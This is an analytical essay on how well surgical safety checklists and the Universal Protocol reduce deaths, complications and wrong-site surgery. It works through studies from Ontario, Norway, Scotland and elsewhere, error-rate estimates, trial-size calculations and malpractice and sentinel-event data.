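The two largest falls in complications came at hospitals 1 and 5, where the share of patients receiving all six steps did not change. At hospital 5, that share stayed at zero because staff almost never recorded an airway assessment, but the share of patients given timely antibiotics rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. The fall at hospital 1 is harder to explain, because staff there were already doing nearly all of the six steps.

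Across all eight hospitals, timely antibiotics rose from 56.1 to 82.6 per cent of patients. Haynes and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this step cut wound infections by between 33 and 88 per cent. If every patient has the same risk, a rough calculation gives the fall in infections to expect from antibiotics alone. At the top of that range, the infection rate after the checklist, as a fraction of the rate before, would be:

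(1 − 0.88 × 0.826) / (1 − 0.88 × 0.561) ≈ 0.54

That is a fall of about 46 per cent, which matches the 45 per cent the researchers observed. At the bottom of the range, the expected fall is only 11 per cent. Better use of antibiotics could therefore explain the whole drop in infections only on the most generous assumption. Even then, it would leave much of the drop in deaths unexplained.

Haynes and colleagues suggest that teamwork accounted for the rest of the improvement, since every hospital had to adopt team introductions, briefings and debriefings. They cite earlier research linking such practices to up to 80 per cent fewer deaths and complications, but they could not measure how often teams in their own study did these things. The earlier results may also have arisen because teams that brief each other well are better in other respects.

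Urbach, whose own study is described below, cites a review that combined three before-and-after studies and found 43 per cent fewer deaths and 37 per cent fewer complications. Combining the studies makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't make up for the lack of a control group in all three.

### Ontario's disappointing result

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to publicly report how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) used this as a natural experiment in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. For each of 101 hospitals, they used routine health records to compare three months of operations shortly before it adopted a checklist with three months shortly after. Of the 92 hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist, 79 used a Canadian version, 9 had written their own and 4 used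 the WHO's.

The hospitals performed 109,341 procedures in the first period and 106,370 in the second. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant. No hospital had a significant change in deaths. Six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. Urbach and colleagues point out that with thousands of hospitals adopting checklists, many will improve by chance and publish the result.

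This is strong evidence that the checklist did not halve deaths, but weaker evidence that it had no benefit. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well, runs from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 per cent increase. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points was real, there were about 64 fewer deaths in the second period, which would be well worth a few minutes per operation.

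Ontario's patients also had less to gain from the checklist because more of them were at low risk. About 61 per cent went home the same day, compared with about 10 per cent in the eight-hospital study, and a fifth were having eye surgery. Among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate fell from 1.71 to 1.58 per cent, which again was not a significant change. The low-risk patients therefore cannot explain the whole difference between the two studies' results.

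In the detailed results, unplanned returns to the operating room fell, but blood clots in deep veins and prolonged ventilator use became more common, and complications among day patients rose sharply. It is hard to see how a checklist could cause blood clots. With this many comparisons, some will differ by chance, and hospitals may also have begun recording complications more fully. Routine records are a poor way to count complications, as Urbach and colleagues acknowledge, but they are much more reliable for counting deaths.

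Supporters of the checklist objected strongly. In a reply that Longwoods published, a group of Canadians said they were "troubled by the methodology and conclusions" and feared that the paper would do patients a disservice. One of them had travelled across Canada helping hospitals introduce the checklist, so he knew the subject well but had a stake in it.

### A randomised trial in Norway

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the checklist at two Norwegian hospitals in 2009 and 2010, reported in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. They had already run it when Urbach and colleagues complained that nobody had tested the checklist in a randomised trial. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which five surgical specialties (orthopaedics, heart and chest surgery, neurosurgery, general surgery and urology) all started without the checklist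 and switched to it at different times, in random order. The specialties still waiting to switch provided a comparison, which guards against mistaking a general improvement for the checklist's effect.

Complications fell from 19.9 per cent of 2,212 procedures without the checklist to 11.5 per cent of 2,263 procedures in which the team completed all three parts of it. In all 3,083 procedures after the switch to the checklist, including those in which the team skipped some or all of it, the rate was 12.4 per cent. That is the fairer comparison, because teams may be more likely to skip parts of the checklist for sicker patients. Patients also went home 0.8 days earlier on average.

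Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, which could be due to chance. At the smaller hospital, the rate fell from 1.9 to 0.2 per cent, but few patients died there in either period. At the larger hospital, the rate barely changed.

Five groups are too few for random order to even out all the differences between them. Orthopaedic surgery made up 33 per cent of procedures before the switch and 55 per cent after. This matters less than it might, because the share of heart and chest surgery, which had by far the highest complication rate, hardly changed (from 13 to 12.5 per cent). The result also held after statistical adjustment for specialty, age, illness, urgency and date.

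Complications occurred in 12.4 per cent of all 3,083 procedures after the switch and in 11.5 per cent of the 2,263 with a full checklist, which implies a rate of about 15 per cent in the other 820. That is well below the 19.9 per cent before the switch, although teams had completed only part of the checklist in 613 of the 820 cases and none of it in 207. Part of the checklist may have been enough to help, or habits teams learned from it may have carried over to operations where nobody read it out. Some of the improvement may also have had nothing to do with the checklist.

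A later paper by the same group, *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2019), examined 3,702 procedures at one of the hospitals to find out how the checklist worked. When teams completed all three parts, more patients received antibiotics before the incision (63.1 per cent, up from 54.5) and more had a warming blanket (42.4 per cent, up from 35.3). Infections fell from 7.4 to 3.6 per cent.

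These changes in care would be expected to reduce infections, but they look too small to explain the whole fall. The researchers estimated that antibiotics before the incision cut the odds of infection by 46 per cent and that warming patients cut them by 76 per cent. If those estimates are right and the two effects are independent, the extra antibiotics and blankets would reduce infections by only about 12 per cent, but infections halved. As in the eight-hospital study, most of the benefit remains unexplained. Better teamwork might again explain the rest, but when the group surveyed staff in a related study, it did not find the improvement in safety culture it had expected. Staff did report handling complex situations better when they used the checklist.

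### South Carolina, Scotland and the Netherlands

In South Carolina, Gawande's research centre, Ariadne Labs, and the state hospital association invited every hospital to join a twelve-step programme. According to the Harvard Gazette, the steps included adapting the checklist, trying it out on a small scale, and watching and coaching teams as they used it. Fourteen hospitals, with nearly 40 per cent of the state's inpatient surgery, had finished by December 2013. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) compared them with 44 others:

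| Deaths within 30 days of surgery | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that finished the programme | 3.38% | 2.84% |
| Other hospitals | 3.50% | 3.71% |

This design improves on a simple before-and-after study because it compares hospitals that finished the programme with others in the state over the same period. Death rates in the two groups had also followed similar trends before the programme began. But the hospitals chose to take part, and finishing the twelve steps requires capable managers, who may also have been improving surgery in other ways. The comparison group included any hospital that started the programme but gave up. The study therefore shows what happened at hospitals that finished the programme, not what a hospital can expect when it signs up.

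Scotland introduced the checklist nationally between 2008 and 2010. In *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland*, Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues studied 6.8 million procedures from 2000 to 2014. To allow for any steady improvement already under way, they looked for a change in the trend of deaths after the checklist was introduced. According to MDDUS's *Post-surgical deaths in Scotland fall by a third* (2019), mortality fell by 36.6 per cent, to 0.46 deaths per 100 procedures.

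The checklist arrived as part of a larger safety programme, so a change in trend around 2008 cannot show which measure produced it. Infection Control Today carried a statement crediting the fall to the programme and "a number of other surgical safety measures", and Physician's Weekly (2019) described the fall as only partially attributable to the checklist. The researchers included Haynes, Gawande and the Scottish Government's national clinical director for healthcare quality. That doesn't make the result wrong, but the disappointing result in Ontario came from independent researchers.

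The Dutch SURPASS study, by de Vries and colleagues (2010), tested a much longer set of checklists that cover care from before the operation until discharge. Urbach and colleagues count it among the few later studies with an effect as large as the one in the eight hospitals; the others combined a checklist with extensive team training. The Dutch checklists can also catch problems on the ward, where many begin, so their success is weak evidence of what the WHO checklist's 19 items achieve on their own.

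### Did the checklist fail in Ontario, or did teams not use it?

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92 per cent of operations from April to June 2010 and at least 98 per cent afterwards. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* summarises an editorial in which Lucian Leape, a Harvard specialist in patient safety, doubts those figures. Hospitals typically relied on a coordinator, often an operating room nurse, to decide whether a team had completed the list, and the ministry did not require formal team training. When the South Carolina results came out, Gawande told Medical Xpress (2017) that checklists will not save lives if teams treat them as "just ticking a box".

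Urbach and colleagues wrote that inadequate use of the checklist might explain their result, and they raised the question of whether it was "overpromised or underdelivered" in the subtitle of their follow-up, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). But they also noted that 97 of the 101 hospitals had run a special or educational programme, and that Ontario had introduced the checklist much as WHO recommended and as many other places did. If Ontario used it badly, many other health systems probably do too.

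Requiring hospitals to report their use of a checklist did little in Ontario, whether the fault lay with the list or with the way teams used it. So the distinction may not matter much to a health minister, but it matters a great deal to a hospital deciding whether to invest in training.

The claim that teams used the checklist badly also needs a separate test. If supporters blame every disappointing result on poor use and credit every good one to the checklist, no study could count against the checklist. Researchers would have to measure how well teams use it before they know how the patients fared. They would also need trained observers, because the hospitals' own records of checklist use are in doubt.

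Comparing patients within a hospital by whether the team finished the checklist does not show the checklist's effect on deaths. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch study by van Klei and colleagues, in which teams fully completed the checklist for only 39 per cent of operations. Compared with patients treated before the checklist was introduced, the odds of death were 77 per cent lower when the team completed it, 16 per cent higher when the team completed part of it, and 57 per cent higher when the team did none of it. Patients in the last group had no checklist, just like the earlier patients, so the lack of one cannot explain why more of them died. They were probably sicker, and teams skip paperwork in emergencies. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, an audit at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, similarly reports that staff did not fill in the checklist in 38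 per cent of emergency operations.

Sewell and colleagues (2011) avoided this problem by comparing all patients before and after a training programme. *Best Practices for Surgical Safety in Orthopaedics* (Mohamed, Fuad and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study covered 965 orthopaedic patients and that use of the checklist rose from 7.9 to 96.9 per cent. Early complications fell from 8.5 to 7.6 per cent and deaths from 1.9 to 1.6 per cent, but neither change was significant.

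The study by Sewell and colleagues was too small to prove that completing a checklist is not enough, though reviewers often cite it as proof. If the two groups were about equal in size, the results fit anything from a rise in complications of about 2.5 percentage points to a fall of about 4.3. Even if the checklist had cut complications by 36 per cent, as in the eight hospitals, the study would have had only about an even chance of detecting it. Sewell and colleagues also measured whether teams used the list, not how well they used it. Their result could mean that the checklist does little, that teams recited it without thinking, or that it works and the study missed the effect.

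A study by Thomasson and colleagues, which Younis and colleagues describe, gives a clearer glimpse of poor use. In 33 per cent of orthopaedic operations, equipment or implants were missing or faulty even though the team had fully completed the checklist. Since the time-out asks the nurses to confirm that the equipment is available, some of them must have confirmed it without checking. (Others may have checked and missed a fault that appeared only in use.)

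Younis and colleagues also cite a recent systematic review by Alsadoun and colleagues, who attributed much of the variation between studies to local adaptation, staff engagement and hospital culture. This supports the view that how a checklist is used matters more than what it contains, but hospitals with engaged staff also differ from the rest in other ways. The two reviews from 2025 are narrative reviews, which discuss selected studies without formally assessing their quality, so their agreement that good implementation is essential adds little to the underlying evidence.

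A more decisive test would randomly assign coaching to some hospitals that already use the checklist. Observers who did not know which hospitals received coaching would score how teams used the list, and researchers would count deaths and complications from the same kind of records at every hospital. If coaching improved use but not outcomes, it would be hard to keep attributing Ontario's result to poor use. If both improved, the evidence for the checklist would be much stronger, though coaching might also have helped teams in other ways.

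The Norwegian trial is the best evidence so far that introducing the checklist with some training can reduce complications. The checklist may also reduce deaths, but probably by much less than the first study suggested. Hospitals in Ontario reported near-perfect use of the checklist, but their outcomes improved little.

### Why these results say little about wrong surgery

Haynes and colleagues, Urbach and colleagues, and the Norwegian researchers all left wrong surgery out of their lists of complications. The South Carolina and Scottish results cover deaths, and those from Sewell and colleagues cover early complications and deaths. A patient whose surgeon operated on the wrong knee would appear in these statistics only if she also died, developed a complication such as an infection, or had to return to the operating room.

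Counting cases of wrong surgery would not have helped the smaller studies much, because there would have been so few. At 4.5 errors per 10,000 procedures, the highest of the rates mentioned earlier, Haynes and colleagues should have expected fewer than two cases in each phase. The same rate would give about 48 cases among the 106,370 procedures performed in Ontario after the checklist was introduced. Preventing all of them would have lowered the complication rate by less than 0.05 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

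So neither the lack of improvement in Ontario nor the fall in deaths elsewhere is evidence about whether checking the patient and site works. Mohamed and colleagues nevertheless write that checklists significantly reduce wrong-site surgery, although the two studies they discuss under effectiveness, by Haynes and by Sewell, give no figures for it.

In the eight-hospital study, teams confirmed the patient's identity and the site aloud just before the incision for 54.4 per cent of patients before the checklist was introduced and 92.3 per cent afterwards. At one hospital in a richer country, the share rose from 9.5 to 97.2 per cent. The checklist therefore got many teams to do a check they had been skipping, though the study does not show whether they caught any errors that way.

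## Whether these checks reduce wrong-site operations

Wrong surgery is rare, but estimates of its frequency differ by a factor of 50. A systematic review by DeVine and colleagues (2010), cited by Rohrmeier and colleagues, put the rate between 0.09 and 4.5 per 10,000 procedures. That would mean between 683 and 34,000 cases a year in the United States, according to *Innovative Technology System to Prevent Wrong Site Surgery and Capture Near Misses*. Hempel and colleagues (2015) later found a median of 0.09 per 10,000 and a range from 0 to 3.9. Neily, Soncrant and colleagues (2018) used that range as a benchmark for American veterans' hospitals in *Assessment of Incorrect Surgical Procedures Within and Outside the Operating Room*.

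### What the estimates count

The lowest rate seems to come from Kwaan and colleagues (2006), who searched a malpractice insurer's files from 1985 to 2004. According to Stahel and colleagues, Kwaan's team found 25 wrong-site operations among 2,826,367, or 0.09 per 10,000. At that rate, a large hospital would have one every five to ten years, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Incidence, patterns, and prevention of wrong-site surgery* (2008), a summary on an American government website.

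Hempel's median of 0.09 may simply be Kwaan's estimate. *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events* (Bettis, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes Hempel's review as restricted to studies published after the Universal Protocol took effect. Kwaan's paper would qualify because it appeared in 2006, although nearly all its operations took place before the protocol. If it did supply the median, 0.09 is a poor guide to how often wrong surgery happens under the current rules.

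Kwaan and colleagues could count only errors that reached the insurer. A patient whose surgeon biopsied the wrong spot, apologised and then biopsied the right one may never make a claim. If only one affected patient in ten made a claim, the true rate would be ten times as high. The researchers also excluded operations at the wrong level of the spine from their rate. Relias Media's *Wrong-site surgery rare, major injuries even more so* gives the full count as 40 cases, 15 of them spinal. Including the spinal cases would raise the rate to 0.14 per 10,000.

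The error rate also depends on which operations are counted. Neurosurgeons surveyed by Jhawar and colleagues estimated 13 wrong-level operations per 10,000 disc removals in the lower back, nearly 150 times Kwaan's rate for surgery in general. Every disc removal carries a risk of opening the wrong level, but many other operations have only one possible site. Among veterans, Neily and colleagues found about 1.5 errors per 10,000 operations in both dentistry and neurosurgery, 1.1 in eye surgery, and 1 or less in every other specialty.

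Some counts also include procedures outside the operating room. Seiden and Barach (2006) estimated that there are 1,300 to 2,700 cases of wrong surgery in the United States each year, many of them in outpatients, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Wrong-side/wrong-site, wrong-procedure, and wrong-patient adverse events*. The national range of 683 to 34,000 cases implies about 76 million procedures a year, so their estimate is equivalent to 0.17 to 0.36 cases per 10,000 procedures.

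| Estimate | Errors counted | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Kwaan and colleagues | Errors known to one insurer, without spinal cases | 0.09 |
| Kwaan and colleagues | The same, with spinal cases | 0.14 |
| Seiden and Barach | Errors in and outside the operating room, from several databases | 0.17–0.36 |
| Neily and colleagues | Staff reports from veterans' operating rooms, including wrong and expired implants | 0.53 |
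| Jhawar and colleagues | Surgeons' recollections of wrong-level disc removals in the lower back | 13 |

Most of these data depend on people's willingness to report errors. *Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Wrong-Site Surgeries* puts the share of sentinel events reported to the Joint Commission at only 2 per cent. Misclassified reports can inflate the count. In *Can the surgical checklist reduce the risk of wrong site surgery*, Panesar, Noble and colleagues (2011) read 316 English reports filed as wrong-site surgery in orthopaedics and found that 183 were about something else.

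The veterans' figure is probably the best of these for hospital surgery. Its denominator is an actual count of operations, and since 2010 two offices have compared their records every quarter to find missing cases. But it still relies on staff to report their own errors.

### Why a trial is nearly impossible

Suppose researchers want to test whether a check halves the rate of wrong surgery. They randomly assign operations to be done with or without it, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect with the usual two-sided 5 per cent test. If p₁ is the rate without the check and p₂ the rate with it, the number of operations they need in each group is approximately:

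n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent test and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of success. At a rate of 0.09 per 10,000, p₁ is 0.000009 and p₂ is 0.0000045:

n = 7.84 × 0.0000135 / 0.0000045² ≈ 5.2 million

With 5.2 million operations in each group, the researchers should expect about 47 errors without the check and 23 with it. Panesar and colleagues cite a figure of 4.2 million operations a year in England, so the whole trial would need about two and a half years' worth. If the check prevented only a quarter of errors, each group would need about 24 million operations.

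The trial needs fewer operations if wrong surgery is more common. To detect a halving, researchers need about 47 errors in the group without the check, whatever the rate. That takes nearly 900,000 operations in each group at the veterans' rate, but a little over 100,000 at the highest estimate, 4.5 per 10,000. Each group in the Ontario study of surgical checklists was about that size, so the study might have detected a halving of wrong surgery if the highest estimate is right and if it had counted such errors reliably.

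Real trials would need to be even larger, because researchers would have to randomise whole hospitals. If they randomised individual operations, a team that had learned to pause before one operation might also do so before the next, even if that one was in the comparison group. Operations in the same hospital share staff and habits, so each extra one adds less information than an operation at another hospital. American hospitals also cannot easily serve as a comparison group, since the Joint Commission already requires the checks for accreditation.

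Even a very large trial could give the wrong answer if the hospitals given the new check also became more willing to report errors, because their recorded error rate might rise while their true rate fell. Researchers would need to find errors without relying on staff to report them, such as by comparing consent forms with operation notes in every case.

Because wrong-site operations are rare, researchers can count near misses instead. *Innovative Technology System* tested a device that records the surgeon describing the planned operation to the patient in the clinic. Staff play back the recording on the day of surgery, and the device withholds the scalpel until the team has completed the time-out. In 487 operations, staff recorded 17 mismatches, or 3.5 per cent. In one case, a patient who needed a right knee replacement had signed a consent form for the left.

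At that rate, about 1,300 operations in each group would be enough to detect a halving of near misses, but the result would be hard to interpret because near misses could fall if clinics made fewer booking errors or if nurses noticed fewer of them. *Innovative Technology System* also acknowledges that standard checks could have caught the 17 mismatches, so it does not show what the device added. Three of the paper's five authors had invested in the company that makes the device.

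### Would the checks have prevented known errors?

Another method is to review past errors and judge whether the checks would have stopped them. Kwaan and colleagues could get medical records for 13 of their 25 cases, and judged that following the Universal Protocol might have prevented 8 of the 13, or 62 per cent. Across all 25 cases, the share could range from 32 per cent, if the protocol would have prevented none of the other 12, to 80 per cent, if it would have prevented all of them.

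Panesar and colleagues examined whether the WHO checklist could have prevented orthopaedic errors that English hospitals had reported to a national database in 2008. Two reviewers, one clinical and one not, rated how likely the checklist was to have prevented each incident. They concluded that it could have prevented 28 of 133 incidents, or 21 per cent.

| What went wrong | Reports | Preventable by the checklist |
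|---|---|---|
| Wrong side on the consent form | 52 | 4 |
| Wrong side on the operating list | 51 | 0 |
| Nerve block on the wrong side | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong side marked on the patient | 9 | 4 |
| Prosthesis for the wrong side | 5 | 5 |
| Operation on the wrong side | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong patient | 1 | 0 |

The overall share is low because more than three-quarters of the reports concern wrong entries on a list or consent form. A checklist read in the operating room cannot prevent a wrong entry made earlier, but it may stop that entry from leading to surgery on the wrong side. Of the 30 incidents that did not involve these two kinds of paperwork error, the checklist could have prevented 24, or 80 per cent.

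Only 12 of the 133 incidents caused harm, and the reviewers thought the checklist could have prevented 10 of them (83 per cent). The researchers' confidence interval runs up to an impossible 104 per cent. An exact method gives an interval of about 52 to 98 per cent, which includes Kwaan's 62 per cent, so the two studies' results do not clearly differ for errors that reached patients.

*Safer and faster* (Kupka, Renouard and colleagues, 2026), a later study of a checklist for dental implants, cites the 21 per cent figure out of context, as the share of all wrong-side errors that a checklist could avoid. It presents this as evidence that checklists are "remarkably effective", though it would mean that checklists miss about four errors in five. The figure describes a set of reports that were mostly near misses, so it is a poor estimate of how many wrong operations a checklist would prevent.

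The preventable share also depends on which checks are considered and on the reviewers' standards. The Universal Protocol, unlike the WHO checklist, includes checks early enough to catch a faulty booking. Reviewers judging the same checks may still disagree about what counts as preventable. Panesar's two reviewers agreed almost perfectly, which shows that they applied the same standard, but that standard could still be wrong.

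Hindsight can bias all such judgements. A reviewer who knows that the surgeon opened the wrong knee can easily imagine a nurse reading the consent form and noticing the mistake, but the nurse on the day did not know there was one to find. Reviewers may also assume that the team would have done the checks carefully, although a formal time-out failed to prevent the error in 31 of the Pennsylvania cases. The share judged preventable is therefore closer to what the checks could achieve at their best than to what they achieve in an ordinary hospital.

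### What happened after hospitals introduced the checks

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US veterans, has an unusually long record of wrong surgery. Neily and colleagues combined data from three periods spanning 2001 to 2017 and covering 6.6 million operations. The rate of the most serious errors in the operating room fell from 1.74 to 0.47 per 100,000, a drop of 73 per cent. The downward trend is unlikely to be due to chance, but the numbers are small. At around 400,000 operations a year, these rates amount to about seven serious errors a year at the start and two at the end.

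The rate of all reported errors in the operating room rose over part of the same period, from 0.4 per 10,000 operations in 2006–2009 to 0.53 in 2010–2017. Better reporting probably explains much of this. A notification system introduced in 2010 made it clear that staff had to report implanting expired lenses, and the later figures include 52 such cases. The Joint Commission does not count these as wrong surgery. Without them, the later rate would be between 0.37 and 0.39, almost the same as before.

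The veterans' hospitals had fewer serious errors but no clear fall in errors overall, so the researchers' conclusion that both the number and the severity fell holds only for the most serious cases. Local managers decide how serious an error is, and over the years they may have started rating similar errors as less serious. Teams may also have noticed errors sooner and stopped before doing much damage, in which case the checks would have helped without changing the total.

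The researchers argue that staff had not simply stopped reporting, because reports of near misses showed no clear downward trend. Their argument is reasonable, but it does not show which measure made surgery safer. The veterans' hospitals also circulated lessons from past errors and discussed them in quarterly calls, and the study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checks.

Algie and colleagues (2015) looked for stronger evidence in a Cochrane review, *Interventions for reducing wrong‐site surgery and invasive clinical procedures*. They accepted randomised trials, other controlled studies, and time series with at least three measurements before and three after a change. They screened more than 6,500 references up to January 2014 and found two eligible studies. Both were time series, and neither was of high quality.

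One of the two studies took place at a Taiwanese university hospital where dentists had extracted the wrong tooth in about 3 of every 10,000 extractions between 1996 and 1998. The hospital investigated each case, wrote guidelines and trained its junior dentists. Over the next three years, they performed 28,084 extractions without removing a wrong tooth. At the earlier rate, they would have removed about nine wrong teeth, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. But the error rate had nearly doubled in the last year before the training, and hospitals often act when a problem is at its worst, so the rate might have fallen anyway. The study also tested training based on the hospital's own mistakes, not the Universal Protocol.

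The other study, by Vachhani and colleagues (2013), did test the Universal Protocol. It covered 22,743 neurosurgical operations in Peoria, Illinois, and found a significantly lower rate of wrong-site surgery after the protocol than before. That comparison is misleading if the rate was already falling, so the Cochrane reviewers fitted separate trends to the years before and after the protocol and looked for a sudden drop between them.

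In the Peoria study, wrong-site surgery had been declining steeply before the protocol was introduced and was already close to zero. The estimated drop at its introduction was 7.8 cases per 10,000 operations, but the data were consistent with anything from a drop of 17.6 to a rise of 2. The decline then levelled off, as it had to once few errors were left to prevent. The study does not show that the protocol worked, but it is also poor evidence that the protocol failed, because there was so little room for improvement.

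A separate review by Treadwell and colleagues (2014), which the Cochrane reviewers discuss, covered 33 studies of hospitals introducing the Universal Protocol or the WHO checklist. It linked the WHO checklist to fewer deaths and complications but found no research on whether either prevents wrong-site surgery.

### Malpractice payments

Bettis and colleagues used the National Practitioner Data Bank's records of payments made on behalf of American doctors, which go back to 1990. Reports of operating on or treating the "wrong body part" fell by 3.6 per cent a year between 2004 and 2025, or about 54 per cent in total.

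Most of this decline reflects a fall in malpractice payments of every kind. The odds that a payment report involved a "wrong body part" fell by only 0.9 per cent a year, or about 17 per cent over the period. This smaller decline might reflect safer surgery, but payments are a poor measure of how often errors happen. Many injured patients never claim, some claims involving errors close without payment, and one error can produce several reports if more than one doctor pays.

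The database leaves out payments made only on behalf of a hospital. Between 2012 and 2024, the share of American doctors in private practice fell from 60 to 42 per cent. Hospitals often handle claims against the doctors they employ, so more settlements may now name only the hospital. Bettis and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the whole decline even if errors were as common as before.

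Payments also lag behind errors, typically by three years. Many of the 2004 payments must therefore concern operations from around 2001, so the start of the series partly reflects surgery done before the Universal Protocol. Changes in state malpractice law during the 2000s may also have reduced payments.

In the same data, reports of objects left inside patients fell by 4.1 per cent a year, slightly faster than reports of surgery on the wrong body part, and the odds that a report concerned such an object fell by 1.5 per cent a year. Verification and site marking do not prevent surgeons from leaving objects behind, so if the protocol had driven the decline, reports of wrong body parts should have fallen faster. This makes it harder to credit the protocol, although the comparison is imperfect because hospitals were also working to prevent lost sponges, and a national campaign against them began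 in 2004.

Reports of wrong surgery to the Joint Commission show no matching fall, though they depend on hospitals' willingness to report.

### The argument that the Universal Protocol works

Since no trial has settled the question, the case for the protocol rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Most wrong surgery begins with a mistake that someone could detect before the incision.
2. Verification, site marking and the time-out detect such mistakes when staff do them properly.
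3. Staff usually do them properly.
4. Without the protocol, staff would have missed many of the mistakes it catches.

The evidence that most mistakes are detectable is strong. In Pennsylvania's early reports, staff or patients caught more than half of the errors before they reached the patient, and a large share of the rest involved conflicting records or a side that somebody could have checked. The main exceptions are drifting to the wrong vertebra after the incision and errors in the original record, such as swapped biopsy results.

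There is moderate evidence that the checks can detect these mistakes. In Pennsylvania, patients and consent forms stopped many errors, and the case reviews by Kwaan and Panesar suggest that good checks would have prevented most of the errors that reached patients. But both reviews relied on hindsight, and together they covered only 25 such errors.

There is little reason to believe that staff usually do the checks properly. In the Zhongshan survey, fewer than a third of staff said the whole team stopped work for the time-out. In the veterans' hospitals, problems with the time-out made up 28 per cent of the causes that investigators identified, more than any other category. These investigations covered only operations that went wrong, so they do not show how often teams neglect the time-out when nothing goes wrong. American hospitals may also do the checks better than those in Zhongshan.

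The evidence is weakest for the premise about what would have happened without the protocol. Many surgeons marked the site before 2004, and a nurse who notices a mismatch during the time-out might have noticed it anyway. In Peoria, the rate fell steeply without the protocol. But the protocol might well have prevented the wrong amputation in the Willie King case. It probably makes the most difference in hospitals that had no routine of their own, but the available studies don't compare such hospitals with others.

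If all four premises were true, wrong surgery should have become less common after 2004. The fall in serious errors among veterans is consistent with this, but the flat overall rate and the payment data give it little support. Better reporting could easily hide a modest benefit, so the lack of a clear decline does not show that the protocol failed.

It is therefore reasonable to believe that the protocol prevents some wrong surgery, but nobody can say with confidence how much. AHRQ PSNet's *Wrong site wrong procedure and wrong patient surgery* similarly notes that many cases would still occur even if every hospital followed the protocol fully.

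The value of a check depends on how common wrong surgery is as well as how much the check reduces it. Suppose the time-out takes one minute and halves the rate of wrong surgery. If the rate without it is 0.09 per 10,000, hospitals would spend about 3,700 hours of operating room time to prevent one error. At the veterans' rate of 0.53 they would spend about 630 hours, and at 4.5 about 74. The team may also discover a missing implant or a forgotten antibiotic during the time-out, so it could be worthwhile even at the lowest rate. Repeating checks against the same documents is harder to justify. Kwaan and colleagues similarly warned in 2006 that site-verification protocols could make hospitals less efficient without preventing every error.

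## Why wrong-site errors persist

More than two decades after the Universal Protocol took effect, hospitals in the United States and England still report wrong surgery every week. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025) counts 127 cases among 1,575 sentinel events in 2024. Of the 127, 68 per cent were wrong-site, 12 per cent wrong-patient, 11 per cent wrong-procedure and 9 per cent wrong-implant, usually a lens. Of the 86 wrong-site cases, 48 were on the wrong side of the body. No patient died, but 87 per cent suffered severe harm, including 36 per cent with permanent harm.

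Joint Commission staff discussed each investigation with the hospital and recorded 1,520 contributing factors, about 12 per case. The most common were staff not following policies (12 per cent of all factors), a missing or incomplete time-out (10 per cent), team members not sharing the same understanding of the case (10 per cent) and fixation on one task (9 per cent). Time-out problems made up about 150 of the factors, which is more than the number of cases, so some cases must have had more than one. Such problems may have played a part in most of the cases rather than a tenth of them.

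The English figures give more detail on what happened. NHS England (2026), which oversees the public health service there, provisionally counted 403 never events between April 2025 and March 2026. It classed 166 of them as wrong-site surgery, a category that also includes wrong patients and wrong procedures:

| What happened | Events |
|---|---|
| Procedure on the wrong side or site | 40 |
| Nerve block at the wrong site | 38 |
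| Injection on the wrong side or site | 30 |
| Wrong skin lesion removed or biopsied | 22 |
| Procedure meant for another patient | 17 |
| Procedure not in the surgical plan | 8 |
| Incision on the wrong side or site | 6 |
| Wrong procedure | 4 |
| Removal of something the surgeon had planned to keep | 1 |

The 166 cases exclude 50 wrong implants, which NHS England counts separately, and extractions of the wrong tooth, which it took off the list in 2018.

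### What the counts can't show

The Joint Commission received 94 reports of wrong surgery in 2020, 118 in 2021, 89 in 2022, 112 in 2023 and 127 in 2024. Hospitals report voluntarily, and the Joint Commission warns against drawing any conclusion from these counts about trends or relative frequency.

An investigation by The Dallas Morning News found at least 200 reported never events a year at Texas hospitals, including wrong surgery and objects left inside patients, according to Texas Public Radio's *New investigation reveals hundreds of Texans have suffered from potentially deadly surgical mistakes* (2026). The Joint Commission's national total for those two categories in 2024 was 246. The definitions may not match exactly, but Texas has less than a tenth of the country's population, so the national figure is almost certainly far too low.

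English hospitals have to report never events, but their figures are also hard to compare over time. A later release from NHS England (2026) lists 93 never events from April to June 2026, 44 of them wrong-site surgery, compared with 102 never events in the same months of 2025. The fall may not be real, because hospitals had almost ten months to report the 2025 events before NHS England extracted the data, but only 17 days after the end of June to report the 2026 ones. The newer figures also combine two reporting systems, while the older ones came from one. Of the 2026 events, 28 appeared only in the newly added system, so the 2025 count might have been higher if NHS England had used both.

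### Needles before the time-out

Nerve blocks and other injections made up 68 of the 166 English events (41 per cent). In the Joint Commission's data, blocks and injections for pain made up a third of the wrong-side cases.

Many of these errors happen before the time-out. An anaesthetist often gives a nerve block while the surgeon is elsewhere, with only an assistant present. The needle may go in some distance from the surgeon's mark. In a block for knee surgery, for example, it can enter at the groin while a blanket covers the marked knee. Staff may also have turned the patient over, so the leg that was on the anaesthetist's left is now on the right.

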